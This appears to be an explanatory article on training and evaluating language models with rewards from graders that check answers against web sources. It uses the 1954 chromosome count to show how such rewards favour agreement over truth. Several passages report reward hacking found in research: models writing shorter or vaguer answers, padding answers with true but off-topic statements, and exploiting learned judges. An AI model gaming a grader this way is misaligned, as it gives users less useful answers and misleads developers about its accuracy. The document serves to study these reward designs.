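# Rewarding agreement with retrievable sources versus rewarding being right

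## What does it mean to reward agreement with sources?

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, increasingly train and test them with automatic graders. A grader is a program, usually another language model, that scores answers. To score a factual answer, many graders search the web and give a high score if the answer agrees with the documents they find. A reward computed this way is a search-graded reward. Developers use it to make models more accurate, and on most questions it should do that, since published sources are usually right. But the reward measures agreement with the documents, so a wrong answer that agrees with them can also get a high score.

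The number of chromosomes in a human body cell is a good example. From the early 1920s until 1956, biologists believed the number was 48. The American biologist Theophilus Painter had settled on that figure although his best cells showed only 46, and over the next three decades at least 40 studies confirmed it, according to Ferguson-Smith (2015), in *History and evolution of cytogenetics*. Then Tjio and Levan, working in Sweden, improved the method for spreading chromosomes out under a microscope. Their paper, *The Chromosome Number of Man* (1956), reported 46 in all but 4 of 265 cells.

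Suppose a grader with every textbook of 1954 marks two answers, "48" and "46", to the question of how many chromosomes human cells have. It gives "48" full marks and "46" nothing. With the textbooks of 1960, it would reverse the scores. The grader would have followed its instructions correctly both times, even though the right answer was always 46.

People behaved much as the grader would have. Tjio and Levan mention another team that had suspended a study of human liver cells because it kept counting 46 chromosomes and could not find all 48. *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation* recounts that several other scientists also counted 46 and presumed that their own technique was at fault. This is deference, which means giving the sources' answer because the sources give it, whatever one's other evidence indicates. It was not stupid, because damaged cells lose chromosomes,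 which could explain a count below 48, and anyone without a microscope had no better answer than the textbook's.

### How a grader's scores change a model

In training by reward, or reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question and a grader scores each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This loop repeats with other questions. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for outside developers, describes the end product as a model that optimises for "your grader's understanding of quality". That description is literally accurate, because the grader's scores are the only information in the loop about whether an answer was good.

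*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the arithmetic for one common version. The model writes 16 answers per question, and the algorithm judges each against the rest of its group:

advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If the 1954 grader gives a reward of 1 for "48" and 0 for "46", and 12 of the 16 answers are "48", the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each "48" then has an advantage of +0.58 and each "46" has −1.73. If only one answer in the group is "46", its advantage falls to −3.87. The rarer the dissenting answer, the more strongly the algorithm penalizes each instance of it. The signs reverse when the grader uses the textbooks of 1960. If all 16 answers are "48", every reward equals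 the mean and the model learns nothing from the group, so a true answer that the model never tries cannot earn a reward under any grader.

If a grader made its mistakes at random, their effects on the model would largely cancel out over many questions. But the grader of 1954 marks "46" down every time. This is a systematic grader error, a mistake that depends on the content of the answer, and a model can learn it as it learns anything else.

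### Three relations between a claim and its sources

A claim can stand in three relations to the documents that a grader retrieves. They may confirm it (the claim is supported), deny it (contradicted) or not mention it (unaddressed). None of these settles whether the claim is true. With the textbooks of 1954 as the retrieved documents, it is easy to fill in all six combinations:

| | True claim | False claim |
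|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | Men have one X and one Y chromosome. | A human body cell has 48 chromosomes. |
| **Contradicted** | A human body cell has 46 chromosomes. | A human body cell has 24 chromosomes. |
| **Unaddressed** | In chronic myeloid leukaemia, the diseased cells usually carry a shortened chromosome. | In chronic myeloid leukaemia, the diseased cells usually carry two extra chromosomes. |

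The consensus is the position that most qualified sources state at a given date. The favoured count of human chromosomes was 24 at the end of the nineteenth century, and in 1954 the consensus was 48. A claim of 46 was then contrarian, meaning that it contradicted the consensus. The claims about the shortened leukaemia chromosome, found in 1960, were novel, meaning that no source had yet made or denied them.

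A claim is judged as supported or contradicted only against the documents that the search returned, which are a smaller set than everything in print. Painter wrote in 1921 that his clearest preparations showed only 46 chromosomes. A textbook of the time would have contradicted a count of 46, but if the search had returned Painter's paper instead, it might have given that count some support.

It is also easy to treat a claim as false when the documents simply do not mention it. OpenAI's guide contains a small example, in which a sample grader scores answers about an invented company against the company's security policy. The policy does not mention whether the company encrypts data in transit, and the reference answer states this and calls for a review. Yet the sample scoring rules give zero to the answer that data is not encrypted in transit and label it "factually incorrect". That answer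 deserves a low score for overconfidence because nothing supports it, but the policy does not address the claim, so it could still be true.

### Agreeing, reporting and being right

Three targets for an answer are easy to confuse: agreeing with the sources by asserting the claims in them, correctly reporting what the sources contain, and being right about the world.

In 1954, textbooks said that humans have 48 chromosomes, but the true number is 46. The answer "48" would have agreed with the sources and been wrong. "Textbooks give 48" would have been a correct report, and it is still correct about the textbooks of 1954, while "Textbooks give 46" would have been a false report even though 46 is the true number. A longer answer, "Textbooks give 48, but the clearest cells show 46, and the textbooks are probably wrong," would have been right about both the textbooks and the cells. A grader that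 checked its conclusion against a textbook would still have marked it down, because the conclusion disagrees with the textbook.

Whether a grader should reward agreement with a source depends on the task. If a question is about a company's written policy, the correct answer is whatever the document says, so the grader should compare the answer with the document. For a question about cells, a textbook is only evidence, though often very good evidence. A grader that treats the textbook as the definition of the right answer is rewarding agreement with the textbook, even where the textbook is wrong.

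### Why developers use sources anyway

Some subjects allow an easier and better check. *DeepSeek-R1* describes rewards for mathematics and programming in which a simple rule compares the final answer with a known solution, or a compiler runs the program against a set of tests. DeepSeek's researchers did not use neural networks to judge these tasks because they had found that models learn to exploit such judges during large-scale training.

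Most factual claims have nothing like that. To check the chromosome number properly, Tjio and Levan grew embryonic lung cells, dosed them with a drug that made dividing cells accumulate, waited 12 to 20 hours, soaked the cells in dilute solution for a minute or two, squashed them and counted. DeepSeek's main run used 32 questions per step, 16 answers per question and 10,400 steps, or more than five million answers. No laboratory or panel of experts can grade at that rate. Even searching takes many calls per answer. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured about 52 with the claim-checking method FActScore and about 33 with another, VeriScore. But searching is feasible, and the alternative for most factual questions is a grader that relies on its own memory, which comes largely from the same kind of published text and is harder to inspect.

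Developers can also choose which questions to train on. OpenAI recommends reward training for tasks on which qualified experts independently reach the same answer. This is sensible, because the grader has no stable answer to reward when experts disagree. But it would not have screened out the chromosome question in 1954, when experts agreed on the wrong answer.

### TruthfulQA's definition of truth

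*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), an influential benchmark, shows the gap between what a test defines as true and what it checks. It has 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a popular misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. *TruthfulQA* defines a claim as true only if it is literally correct about the world, so a claim that holds only within a belief system, such as "Libras have friendly personalities", counts as false. Lin, Hilton and Evans say their standard resembles the one "used for scientific articles or Wikipedia".

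Although the definition is about being right, the procedure mostly checks for agreement. The researchers took the true reference answers directly from Wikipedia or another listed source. Of the model answers they judged, about 80% closely matched a true or false reference answer, and about 19% were tautologies, contradictions or nonsense. For the few that remained, the judges looked for sources on sites such as Wikipedia and Our World in Data.

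The substitution did little harm for these questions, and the results make a good case for deferring to sources. The alternative to the source's answer was usually a superstition or a conspiracy theory. With the default prompt, the smallest GPT-3 gave true answers 37% of the time and the largest only 20%, probably because larger models were better at imitating what people write on the web, including their misconceptions. A person with internet access and about two minutes per question scored 94%. The human score is slightly circular, since the answer key came from the same kind of page the person could look up. Still, a model that moved from popular belief towards Wikipedia would have become more accurate.

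The benchmark cannot distinguish a model that is right from one that agrees with good sources, because every question in it came with a supporting source. It also counts "I have no comment" as truthful. A model that gave only that reply would get a perfect truthfulness score, so Lin and colleagues scored informativeness separately. In 1954, when sources gave the human chromosome count as 48, such a benchmark would have scored "no comment" as more truthful than the correct answer, 46.

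Parts of TruthfulQA's answer key have since gone out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined the TruthfulQA questions whose answers change over time and found that about 37% of them had outdated reference answers by July 2025. On 23% of these time-sensitive questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer and the old key marked it wrong. In such cases the facts themselves may have changed, as when India overtook China in population, whereas the chromosome number never did. Either way, a correct answer is marked wrong. The researchers found the current answers by searching Wikipedia and the wider web, so they corrected older sources with newer ones.

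### Who sets the standard?

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) consider how society might hold AI systems to a standard of truth. They distinguish a truthful system, whose statements are true, from an honest one, whose statements match its beliefs. They prefer to enforce truthfulness, partly because nobody can reliably read an AI system's beliefs and partly because a system rewarded for stating a falsehood could satisfy an honesty rule by coming to believe it.

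Somebody then has to decide what is true, and Evans and colleagues accept that every mechanism for doing so will make errors. They therefore propose a modest standard, which is that systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the day could have recognised as such. Evaluators may be wrong even on settled questions, so a system could contradict the consensus as long as it did so without undue confidence and with suitable caveats. For example, it could express the view that the Earth is flat while noting that almost every scientist disagrees. Evans and colleagues recognise that caveats could become so common that users ignore them, and that a skilled deceiver could use them as cover, so a system might also have to state the consensus whenever it departs from it.

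The 1956 paper would have passed this test easily. Tjio and Levan stated the expected chromosome number, reported their own count, and declined to generalise until somebody had checked the cells that produce sperm. Charles Ford and John Hamerton published that check in November of the same year.

*Truthful AI* also recommends that evaluators hear evidence from the system they are judging, mark many verdicts as provisional, and reverse penalties where possible if a punished statement turns out to be true. These safeguards are meant to prevent a "Ministry of Truth", which could arise through political capture or slow ossification. Ossification could happen unintentionally if evaluators relied on AI judges that had passed earlier evaluations, since judges that shared an early mistake would be more likely to pass. The paper suggests grounding verdicts in evidence instead of precedent and considering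 several evaluating bodies, or decentralised ones modelled on Wikipedia. Evans and colleagues concede that having several bodies also creates more targets for capture.

The hardest requirement to meet is that evaluators understand any important topic at least as well as the system they evaluate. Otherwise, when the system makes a claim they cannot verify, they must either penalise the claim and lose whatever the system knew, or accept it and let the system lie freely.

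Later practice still relies on sources but has dropped most of the safeguards. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes two current search-graded rewards. One splits an answer into small claims and counts those that the retrieved evidence supports; the other checks whether anything in the answer contradicts the retrieved documents. Both run automatically during training. The model has no chance to present its own evidence in either reward as described. A training reward is also harder to reverse than a verdict, because a mistaken low score has already changed the weights by the time anyone notices it.

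## How do search-graded rewards work, and which claims do they pay for?

Search-graded rewards grew out of tests of factual accuracy. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) splits a long answer into atomic claims, which each carry one piece of information, compares each claim with Wikipedia and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) follows the same basic steps. VeriScore (2024) does too, but it extracts only verifiable claims and searches Google instead of Wikipedia.

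When developers use such a score as a reward, the model can learn any trick that raises it, including tricks unrelated to accuracy. Two research teams dealt with this problem in different ways, and *Only Say What You Know* later used their two rewards as its baselines.

In both designs, the model writes its answers from memory and only the grader sees the search results. Training therefore teaches the model which claims are likely to agree with what a search would find, not how to look things up.

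### Counting supported claims

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta based the reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) on VeriScore. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, extracts the checkable claims from an answer. A program then searches Google for evidence on each claim, and the language model judges whether the results support it. The original VeriScore software took about two minutes per answer, too slow for training. Chen's team cut this to less than five seconds by running the steps in parallel on 32 high-end graphics processors.

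If the answer contains T claims and the search supports F of them, the reward is:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

The first term is close to precision, the share of claims that are supported. The second rewards detail, using a logarithm so that each additional supported claim adds less than the one before. The third is meant to keep answers relevant and useful. In it, W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to a reference model's, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 regardless of its content.

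In the team's main model, μ is 0.1 and λ is 0, which switches off the detail term. The "+1" in the first term still gives a small bonus for length, although the researchers added it only to avoid dividing by zero. An answer whose only claim is supported scores 1/2 on this term, while an answer with fifty claims, all supported, scores 50/51. "I don't know" contains no claims and scores 0.

The formula also determines when an extra claim is worth making. Suppose the grader will find support for the new claim with probability p. Adding the claim raises the expected value of the first term only if

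(F + p)/(T + 2) > F/(T + 1), which simplifies to p > F/(T + 1).

The new claim's chance of finding support must therefore exceed the answer's current score. The threshold is 90% for an answer with nine claims, all supported, but only 43% for an answer with twenty claims, nine of them supported. Riskier claims can therefore meet the threshold when more of the answer is unsupported.

The probability p can differ from the probability that the claim is true. The two are nearly equal for a fact that appears in every encyclopedia, but p is close to zero for a true claim that nobody has published, however good the evidence for it.

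### Paying for the absence of contradictions

The second design is Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, or Binary RAR. According to *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, the version of the work presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, an answer earns 1 if nothing in it factually contradicts the retrieved evidence and 0 otherwise. The reward does not count claims.

The grader checks answers only against web pages saved before training. Its designers started from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to pick out requests that call for checkable facts. They searched Google for each request, saved up to ten web pages, and dropped the request if they found fewer than three reliable documents. When the model later writes an answer, a keyword search picks eight passages from the saved pages, each up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words)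 long. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, then compares the whole answer with those passages.

Its instructions describe the search results as the factual baseline. Wrong dates, numbers, names, causes and attributions all count as errors, and a single clear contradiction brings the score to 0. Omissions and added information that the documents do not mention don't count as errors.

Saving the documents beforehand reduces the work of grading, but it also affects which claims the grader can check. Chen's grader searches for evidence about the claims in each answer, whereas this one uses pages found before the answer was written. Those pages are less likely to cover an unexpected claim, even if another page on the web confirms or contradicts it. The designers also discarded requests with few reliable documents, so the model gets little training on questions about which little has been published.

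The paper also has a theoretical result, that Binary RAR makes answers with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of error-free answers. The reasoning is short. This kind of training maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and a coefficient β sets the size of the penalty. If training reached the exact optimum, the new probability of an answer y would be

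new probability of y ∝ original probability of y × exp(reward of y / β).

Training multiplies the probability of every answer with a reward of 1 by the same factor, so their proportions relative to each other do not change. If 40% of the original model's answers contained no contradiction and β were very small, each of them would become about 2.5 times as likely and the rest would almost disappear. Under a graded reward such as F/(T + 1), answers with different scores get different factors, so training also shifts the proportions among answers that contain no mistake.

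However, the theorem is about agreement with the eight passages, not accuracy, because it counts an answer as "error-free" if none of them contradicts it. This includes answers with false claims that the passages don't mention, and excludes a fully correct answer if one of the passages wrongly contradicts it.

Both teams distinguish agreement with retrievable sources from being right. Chen and colleagues write that no consistent and precise method exists for checking the accuracy of long answers. The Binary RAR team describes the VeriScore reward as a proxy that a model can over-optimise. Binary RAR's own reward is a proxy for correctness in the same sense.

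### What a true claim earns

Suppose an answer about human cells makes nine claims, and 1954 textbooks support all nine. The answer scores 9/10, or 0.900, on the first term of Chen's reward and 1 under Binary RAR. The table gives the scores after the model adds a tenth claim.

| Tenth claim | Relation to the textbooks of 1954 | Is it true? | F/(T + 1) | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men have one X and one Y chromosome. | Supported | Yes | 0.909 | 1 |
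| A human body cell has 48 chromosomes. | Supported | No | 0.909 | 1 |
| A human body cell has 46 chromosomes. | Contradicted | Yes | 0.818 | 0 |
| A human body cell has 24 chromosomes. | Contradicted | No | 0.818 | 0 |
| In chronic myeloid leukaemia, the diseased cells usually carry a shortened chromosome. | Unaddressed | Yes | 0.818 | 1 |
| In chronic myeloid leukaemia, the diseased cells usually carry two extra chromosomes. | Unaddressed | No | 0.818 | 1 |

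Neither score depends on whether the claim is true. Chen's first term counts only support, so contradicted and unaddressed claims score the same, while binary RAR gives unaddressed claims the same score as supported ones because it checks only for contradictions.

The leukaemia claim is true and novel, but including it lowers the answer's score on Chen's first term from 9/10 to 9/11. Chen's team samples four answers to each question and compares each reward with the average of the four. If only one of the four includes the claim and they are otherwise equal, that answer's reward is 0.061 below the average and the others are 0.020 above it, so training makes the claim less likely. The detail term would not help even if it were switched on, since it also counts only supported claims. The relevance term could help, because winning the comparison adds 0.1 and including the claim loses only 0.082,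 but the judge would have to prefer the answer because of this one claim.

Binary RAR neither penalises nor rewards the leukaemia claim. It treats the false version of the claim the same way, so it does not discourage a model from inventing details that no document mentions.

A true claim that contradicts the retrieved sources does much worse. Under Binary RAR, an answer loses its entire reward for claiming that human cells have 46 chromosomes, even though its other nine claims are correct. Changing 46 to 48 restores the reward. The same change raises Chen's reward only from 0.818 to 0.909.

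Under Binary RAR, a model that doubts the textbook can also say it doesn't know. The reply "I don't know how many chromosomes human cells have" contradicts nothing, so it earns 1, the same as the textbook answer. Under Chen's reward, that reply on its own would score 0 on the first term.

Checking several sources does not remove the problem. *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang et al., 2026) describes RioRAG, a method that computes a training reward by checking small pieces of information, or "nuggets", across sources. The paper reports better factual recall and closer agreement with the retrieved material. Such checks should protect a model from one careless web page, but they would not have helped in 1954, when textbooks agreed on the wrong chromosome number.

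### Did the models become more accurate?

Chen's team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on about 7,000 artificial questions written to resemble real users' questions. They first used 3,000 of these for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates selected good answers, and then used the rest for reinforcement learning. They tested the model on six sets of questions that call for long factual answers. The 2026 conference version of *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports that the hallucination rate, the share of claims without support, fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points and that the answers contained 23% more supported claims.

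Reinforcement learning raised the share of supported claims from 45.0% to 68.1%. Supervised fine-tuning alone reached 55.9%, and it reduced the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers collected in advance, reached 67.8% but lowered answer quality. GPT-4o preferred its answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time, against 54.4% for the team's main model, whose reward combined precision and relevance.

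These figures measure support, because the team used VeriScore for both the reward and the final test. For the test they switched to the original VeriScore software, so the model was not simply exploiting quirks of the training version. Unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer. Most of the missing claims were probably false, because small models often invent details about obscure people and places. But VeriScore cannot separate false claims from true ones for which it found no evidence, so the figures do not show how many true claims also disappeared.

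The Binary RAR results include a more independent check, from two tests with answer keys. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports that on Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, hallucinations fell by 39.3% in long answers and by 54.4% in short ones. For long answers, the measure was again support, and the share of unsupported claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. The short answers came from the two tests: PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame, and GPQA, which consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions written by scientists. The average share of wrong answers on the two fell from 60.6% to 27.6%.

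The researchers did not set those answer keys by searching for support for the model's claims, so this is good evidence that rewarding agreement with documents reduces real mistakes. The model made fewer mistakes because it became better at declining to answer when it was likely to be wrong. After training, it declined 55.2% of the PopQA questions and 27.5% of the GPQA questions, mostly ones that it would otherwise have got wrong. Its accuracy on the PopQA questions it did attempt rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the researchers required an answer to every question, accuracy rose only from 20.2% to 20.6% on PopQA and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA, so the model knew about as much as before.

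Long answers changed in a similar way. After training with Binary RAR, the model's biographies contained 13.6 claims on average, down from 30.0, while the average number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. By this count, unsupported claims fell from about 21 per biography to about five.

Grading without documents did worse. The Binary RAR team also trained Qwen3-8B with a language model that judged the general quality of answers, and the share of unsupported claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised this judge's score by only 0.1, because the judge gave more weight to how thorough an answer looked. A grader that doesn't check documents can therefore make a model less accurate. Search-graded rewards have faults, but deferring more to published sources was an improvement for models like these, whose unaided answers contain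 so many mistakes.

### Shorter and off-topic answers

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. A model can hack a reward for precision by writing less, since one correct fact is easier to produce than fifty. It can also change the subject. Chen and colleagues imagine a model that recites the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question, which would be both accurate and detailed. They saw a milder version in their early experiments. When they asked the model who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law.

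The team trained separate models with different combinations of the reward's parts to see what each part contributed. The win rate in the table is the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward used in training | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
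| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the best factual scores, trained on precision and detail alone, wrote the least helpful answers. Chen and colleagues found that general statements, which were true but had little to do with the question, had inflated both scores. A researcher who looked only at the first two columns would have chosen this model as the best of the six.

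The results are less clear on Chen and colleagues' warning that a reward for precision alone leads to shorter and less detailed answers. In this comparison, the precision-only model made fewer claims in total than the original, about 40 against 46, but more supported claims, 30.0 against 23.5. The small length bonus from the "+1" may be part of the reason.

Binary RAR gives a stronger incentive to be brief, because an extra claim can never raise the score but can lower it. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of contradicting the saved documents, an answer with ten claims has a 60% chance of getting the reward, and one with thirty has a 21% chance. Only the penalty for drifting from the original model keeps the answers informative. When the penalty's weight, β, was 0.001, the model got the reward by writing brief, uninformative answers. At 0.003, it no longer did this.

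Models can cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers if the penalty is too weak, although *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* states in its summary for general readers that they "can't cheat" this way. With a suitable penalty, Binary RAR preserved quality better than a VeriScore reward. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, Qwen3-8B scored 54.7 before training, 53.9 after training with Binary RAR and 42.2 after training with VeriScore.

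The team also tested a variant relevant to novel claims. It scored each answer by the share of its claims that the documents did not contradict, so, as in Binary RAR, an unaddressed claim carried no penalty. A failed search does no harm under this variant, because if every retrieved page is irrelevant, every answer gets the same score. But the model learned to add accurate statements of little relevance, and its helpfulness fell, so removing the penalty for unaddressed claims was not enough to produce a good reward.

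### How AI companies use web-connected graders

AI companies also use graders with web access to test the models they release. The clearest account is in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety and performance. OpenAI took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had a language model with web access look for major and minor factual errors in the answers. By this measure, the share of claims with errors was 26% lower for GPT-5's fast version than for its predecessor, GPT-4o, and 65% lower for the slower reasoning version than for the earlier reasoning model o3.

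To validate the grader, OpenAI had people independently assess the claims the grader had extracted. They agreed with it 75% of the time. When staff examined the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people had, and OpenAI took this as a reason to trust the grader.

An agreement rate of 75% means little unless we know how many claims people and the grader each marked as wrong. If each marked a random half of the claims as wrong, they would agree 50% of the time, and 75% would be well above chance. If each marked a random 10%, they would agree 82% of the time. The inspection of disagreements is more informative, since it suggests that many of them were human oversights. But it can't detect cases in which people and the grader made the same mistake, for instance by relying on the same incorrect page.

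OpenAI's second test used public questions from FActScore and from LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about particular objects or broad concepts. In this test, o3 listed the factual claims in each answer, and other copies of o3 checked them on the web in batches of ten, marking each as true, false or unsure. The grader can use "unsure" for claims that the sources don't address. Neither of the two training rewards has such a verdict, and adding one is one possible remedy for how they treat novel claims.

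OpenAI was still using the method a year later. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's report on its August updates, a grading model with web access checked answers to three sets of difficult prompts: fact-heavy conversations, conversations in which users had reported errors, and medical, legal and financial questions. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol had error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna improved by more than 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions and by about 30% on the other two sets.

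A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported only on conversations that users had flagged. It measured whether the new answer contained any error and whether it repeated the error the user had reported. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. The second measure starts from a user's complaint instead of a search, so it could catch an error that published sources share, if the user knew better. But some users presumably flag correct answers that conflict with what they have read. OpenAI kept a section on user-flagged cases in its October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

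All of these uses are in evaluation. According to the GPT-5 system card, reducing hallucinations was a focus of training, but the card describes the web-connected grader only as a way to measure them. It does report that OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, and used the score as a reward in training. The documented cases of training with search-graded rewards are research models, such as those from Chen's team and the Binary RAR team. The system cards don't establish whether OpenAI trained GPT-5 or its successors this way.

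Evaluation can still influence a model indirectly. If a company compares several training methods and keeps the one whose model scores best with a web-connected grader, it selects for agreement with sources. This selection is much weaker than a reward because it acts on a few finished models instead of on every answer during training.

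## When does the highest-scoring answer stop being the most accurate one?

When answers are graded against search results, the reward is highest for the answer the sources are most likely to support. That is usually also the answer most likely to be true, and the two differ only when a model can predict where the sources are wrong.

Suppose a question has one right answer, and a grader gives 1 to an answer that agrees with its sources and 0 to any other. Let p(a) be the probability that answer a is true, given all the information the model has, and let q(a) be the probability that it agrees with the sources. The most accurate answer is the one with the highest p(a), but an answer's expected reward is q(a), so the highest-scoring answer is the one with the highest q(a).

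Mistakes in the sources don't separate these two choices on their own. Suppose the question has k possible answers and the sources are right with probability r. When they are wrong, they are equally likely to give any of the other answers. Then

q(a) = r · p(a) + (1 − r) · (1 − p(a)) / (k − 1)

As long as r is greater than 1/k, q(a) rises with p(a), so the answer most likely to be true also has the highest expected reward. With two possible answers and sources that are right 97% of the time, an answer with a 60% chance of being true has a 59.4% chance of being supported. A model that can't predict where the sources are wrong therefore maximizes its expected reward by giving its best guess at the truth.

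Suppose a model in 1954 has data that includes the textbooks, which give 48 as the human chromosome number. Its q(48) is close to 1 and its q(46) is close to 0. If its other evidence is weak and it assigns 46 a probability of 20%, "48" is both the highest-scoring answer and the one most likely to be right. If it has data on enough clear cells to assign 46 a probability of 70%, "46" is more likely to be right but gets almost no reward. The highest-scoring answer stops being the most accurate one when the model's evidence makes another answer likelier than the sources' answer.

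### One training step

DeepSeek-R1's training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Suppose a model answers the chromosome question eight times, and six answers repeat the textbook's mistake. The split is three to one, as in the earlier example with 16 answers, so the advantages are the same.

| Answer | Number of answers | Reward | Advantage of each | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
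| 48 | 6 | 1 | +0.58 | +3.46 |
| 46 | 2 | 0 | −1.73 | −3.46 |

If a share v of the group gives the rewarded answer, each of those answers has an advantage of √((1 − v)/v) and each of the others has an advantage of −√(v/(1 − v)). *JURY-RL* (2026) analyses this pattern for models rewarded for agreeing with the majority of their own answers. The advantage of agreeing shrinks towards zero as the majority grows.

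The formula also pushes a model toward the wrong answer when most of its answers are right. If only two of the eight answers are "48", those two get +1.73 each and the six correct answers get −0.58 each. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that a few wrongly rewarded answers can influence training disproportionately in this way. It proposes withholding the positive reward when no answer has a clear majority. That would not have helped in 1954, because the textbooks agreed on 48.

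Once "46" becomes rare, it is also hard to bring back. If each answer has a 25% chance of being "46", about 10% of groups of eight contain no "46". At a 1% chance, 92% of groups contain none, and the model learns nothing from them. A developer who then switched to rewarding agreement with 1960 textbooks would have a "46" to reward in only 8% of groups.

A useful correction has to recognise the right answer as well as reject the wrong one, so distrusting the sources is not enough. *TRUER* (2026) gives an example in which 18 of 32 answers share the same mistake, 10 are correct and four are wrong in other ways. If a checker withdraws the reward from the 18 without giving it to the 10, all 32 answers score zero and there may be nothing to learn from.

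### When is it worth departing from the sources?

The chromosome question is a poor guide to how often a model should disagree with textbooks, because we know how it turned out. Suppose instead that a model answers 1,000 questions and that the sources are right on 970 of them. The table compares four policies, assuming that whenever the model wrongly departs from the sources, the sources were right.

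| Policy | Correct answers | Answers that agree with the sources |
|---|---|---|
| Always defer | 970 | 1,000 |
| Depart 40 times, right in 10 | 950 | 960 |
| Depart 40 times, right in 25 | 980 | 960 |
| Depart on exactly the 30 source errors, always right | 1,000 | 970 |

The model in the second row corrects a third of the sources' mistakes, which gains it 10 correct answers. But it also answers 30 questions incorrectly where the sources are right, so it is less accurate overall than a model that copies the sources.

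Departing from the sources makes a model more accurate only if, on the questions where it departs, its answer is right more often than theirs. If one of the two answers is right on every such question, the model must be right on more than half of them. If both answers are wrong on some questions, a lower success rate can be enough. For example, a model that departs on 40 questions and is right on 15 still gains accuracy if the sources are right on only 12 of the 40.

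A model needs strong evidence to show that the sources have even a 50% chance of being wrong. Before it considers its own evidence, the odds that they are right on a given question are 970 to 30, or about 32 to 1. To bring the chance of an error to 50%, the evidence must therefore be at least 32 times as likely to appear when the sources are wrong as when they are right. The model must also find the correct replacement. A model that corrects half of the 30 errors must raise fewer than 15 false alarms among the other 970 questions to be more accurate than the sources, a rate below about 1.5%. The model in the second row has a false-alarm rate of 3.1%.

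These figures assume that all mistakes are equally harmful. If wrongly departing from the consensus does twice as much harm as repeating a wrong consensus, and one of the two answers is always right, departures must be right more than two-thirds of the time to reduce total harm. The 97% is also only an illustration. The share of contrarian claims that are true varies by field, and the relevant share is the one for questions on which the model is likely to disagree with the consensus.

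The last column of the table shows each model's score under a search-graded reward, which deducts one point for every departure, right or wrong. The reward correctly ranks the deferential model above the model that departs badly. But it also ranks the deferential model above one that answers all 1,000 questions correctly, and it gives the models in the second and third rows the same score, although one gets 30 more answers right. Deferring increases both reward and accuracy for a model below break-even, but above break-even the reward still pushes the model to defer, which makes it less accurate.

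### Random and systematic errors

All graders make mistakes, and some kinds do little harm. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of mistaken rewards, most of them on mathematics and programming. Their review uses two error rates. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. If the errors are random, the average gap in reward between a right and a wrong answer is

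J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A grader that makes each mistake 20% of the time gives right answers an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2, so J, the difference, is 0.6. The model still learns to answer correctly, but more slowly. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, against 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30% were reversed. If J is zero, the model learns nothing from the rewards, and if J is negative, training favours wrong answers.

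On the chromosome question, the 1954 grader accepts every "48" and rejects every "46", so J is −1. Suppose each of the 1,000 questions has two candidate answers and the sources are wrong on 30. The average J is then 0.94, which is high, even though the grader rewards the wrong answer on all 30.

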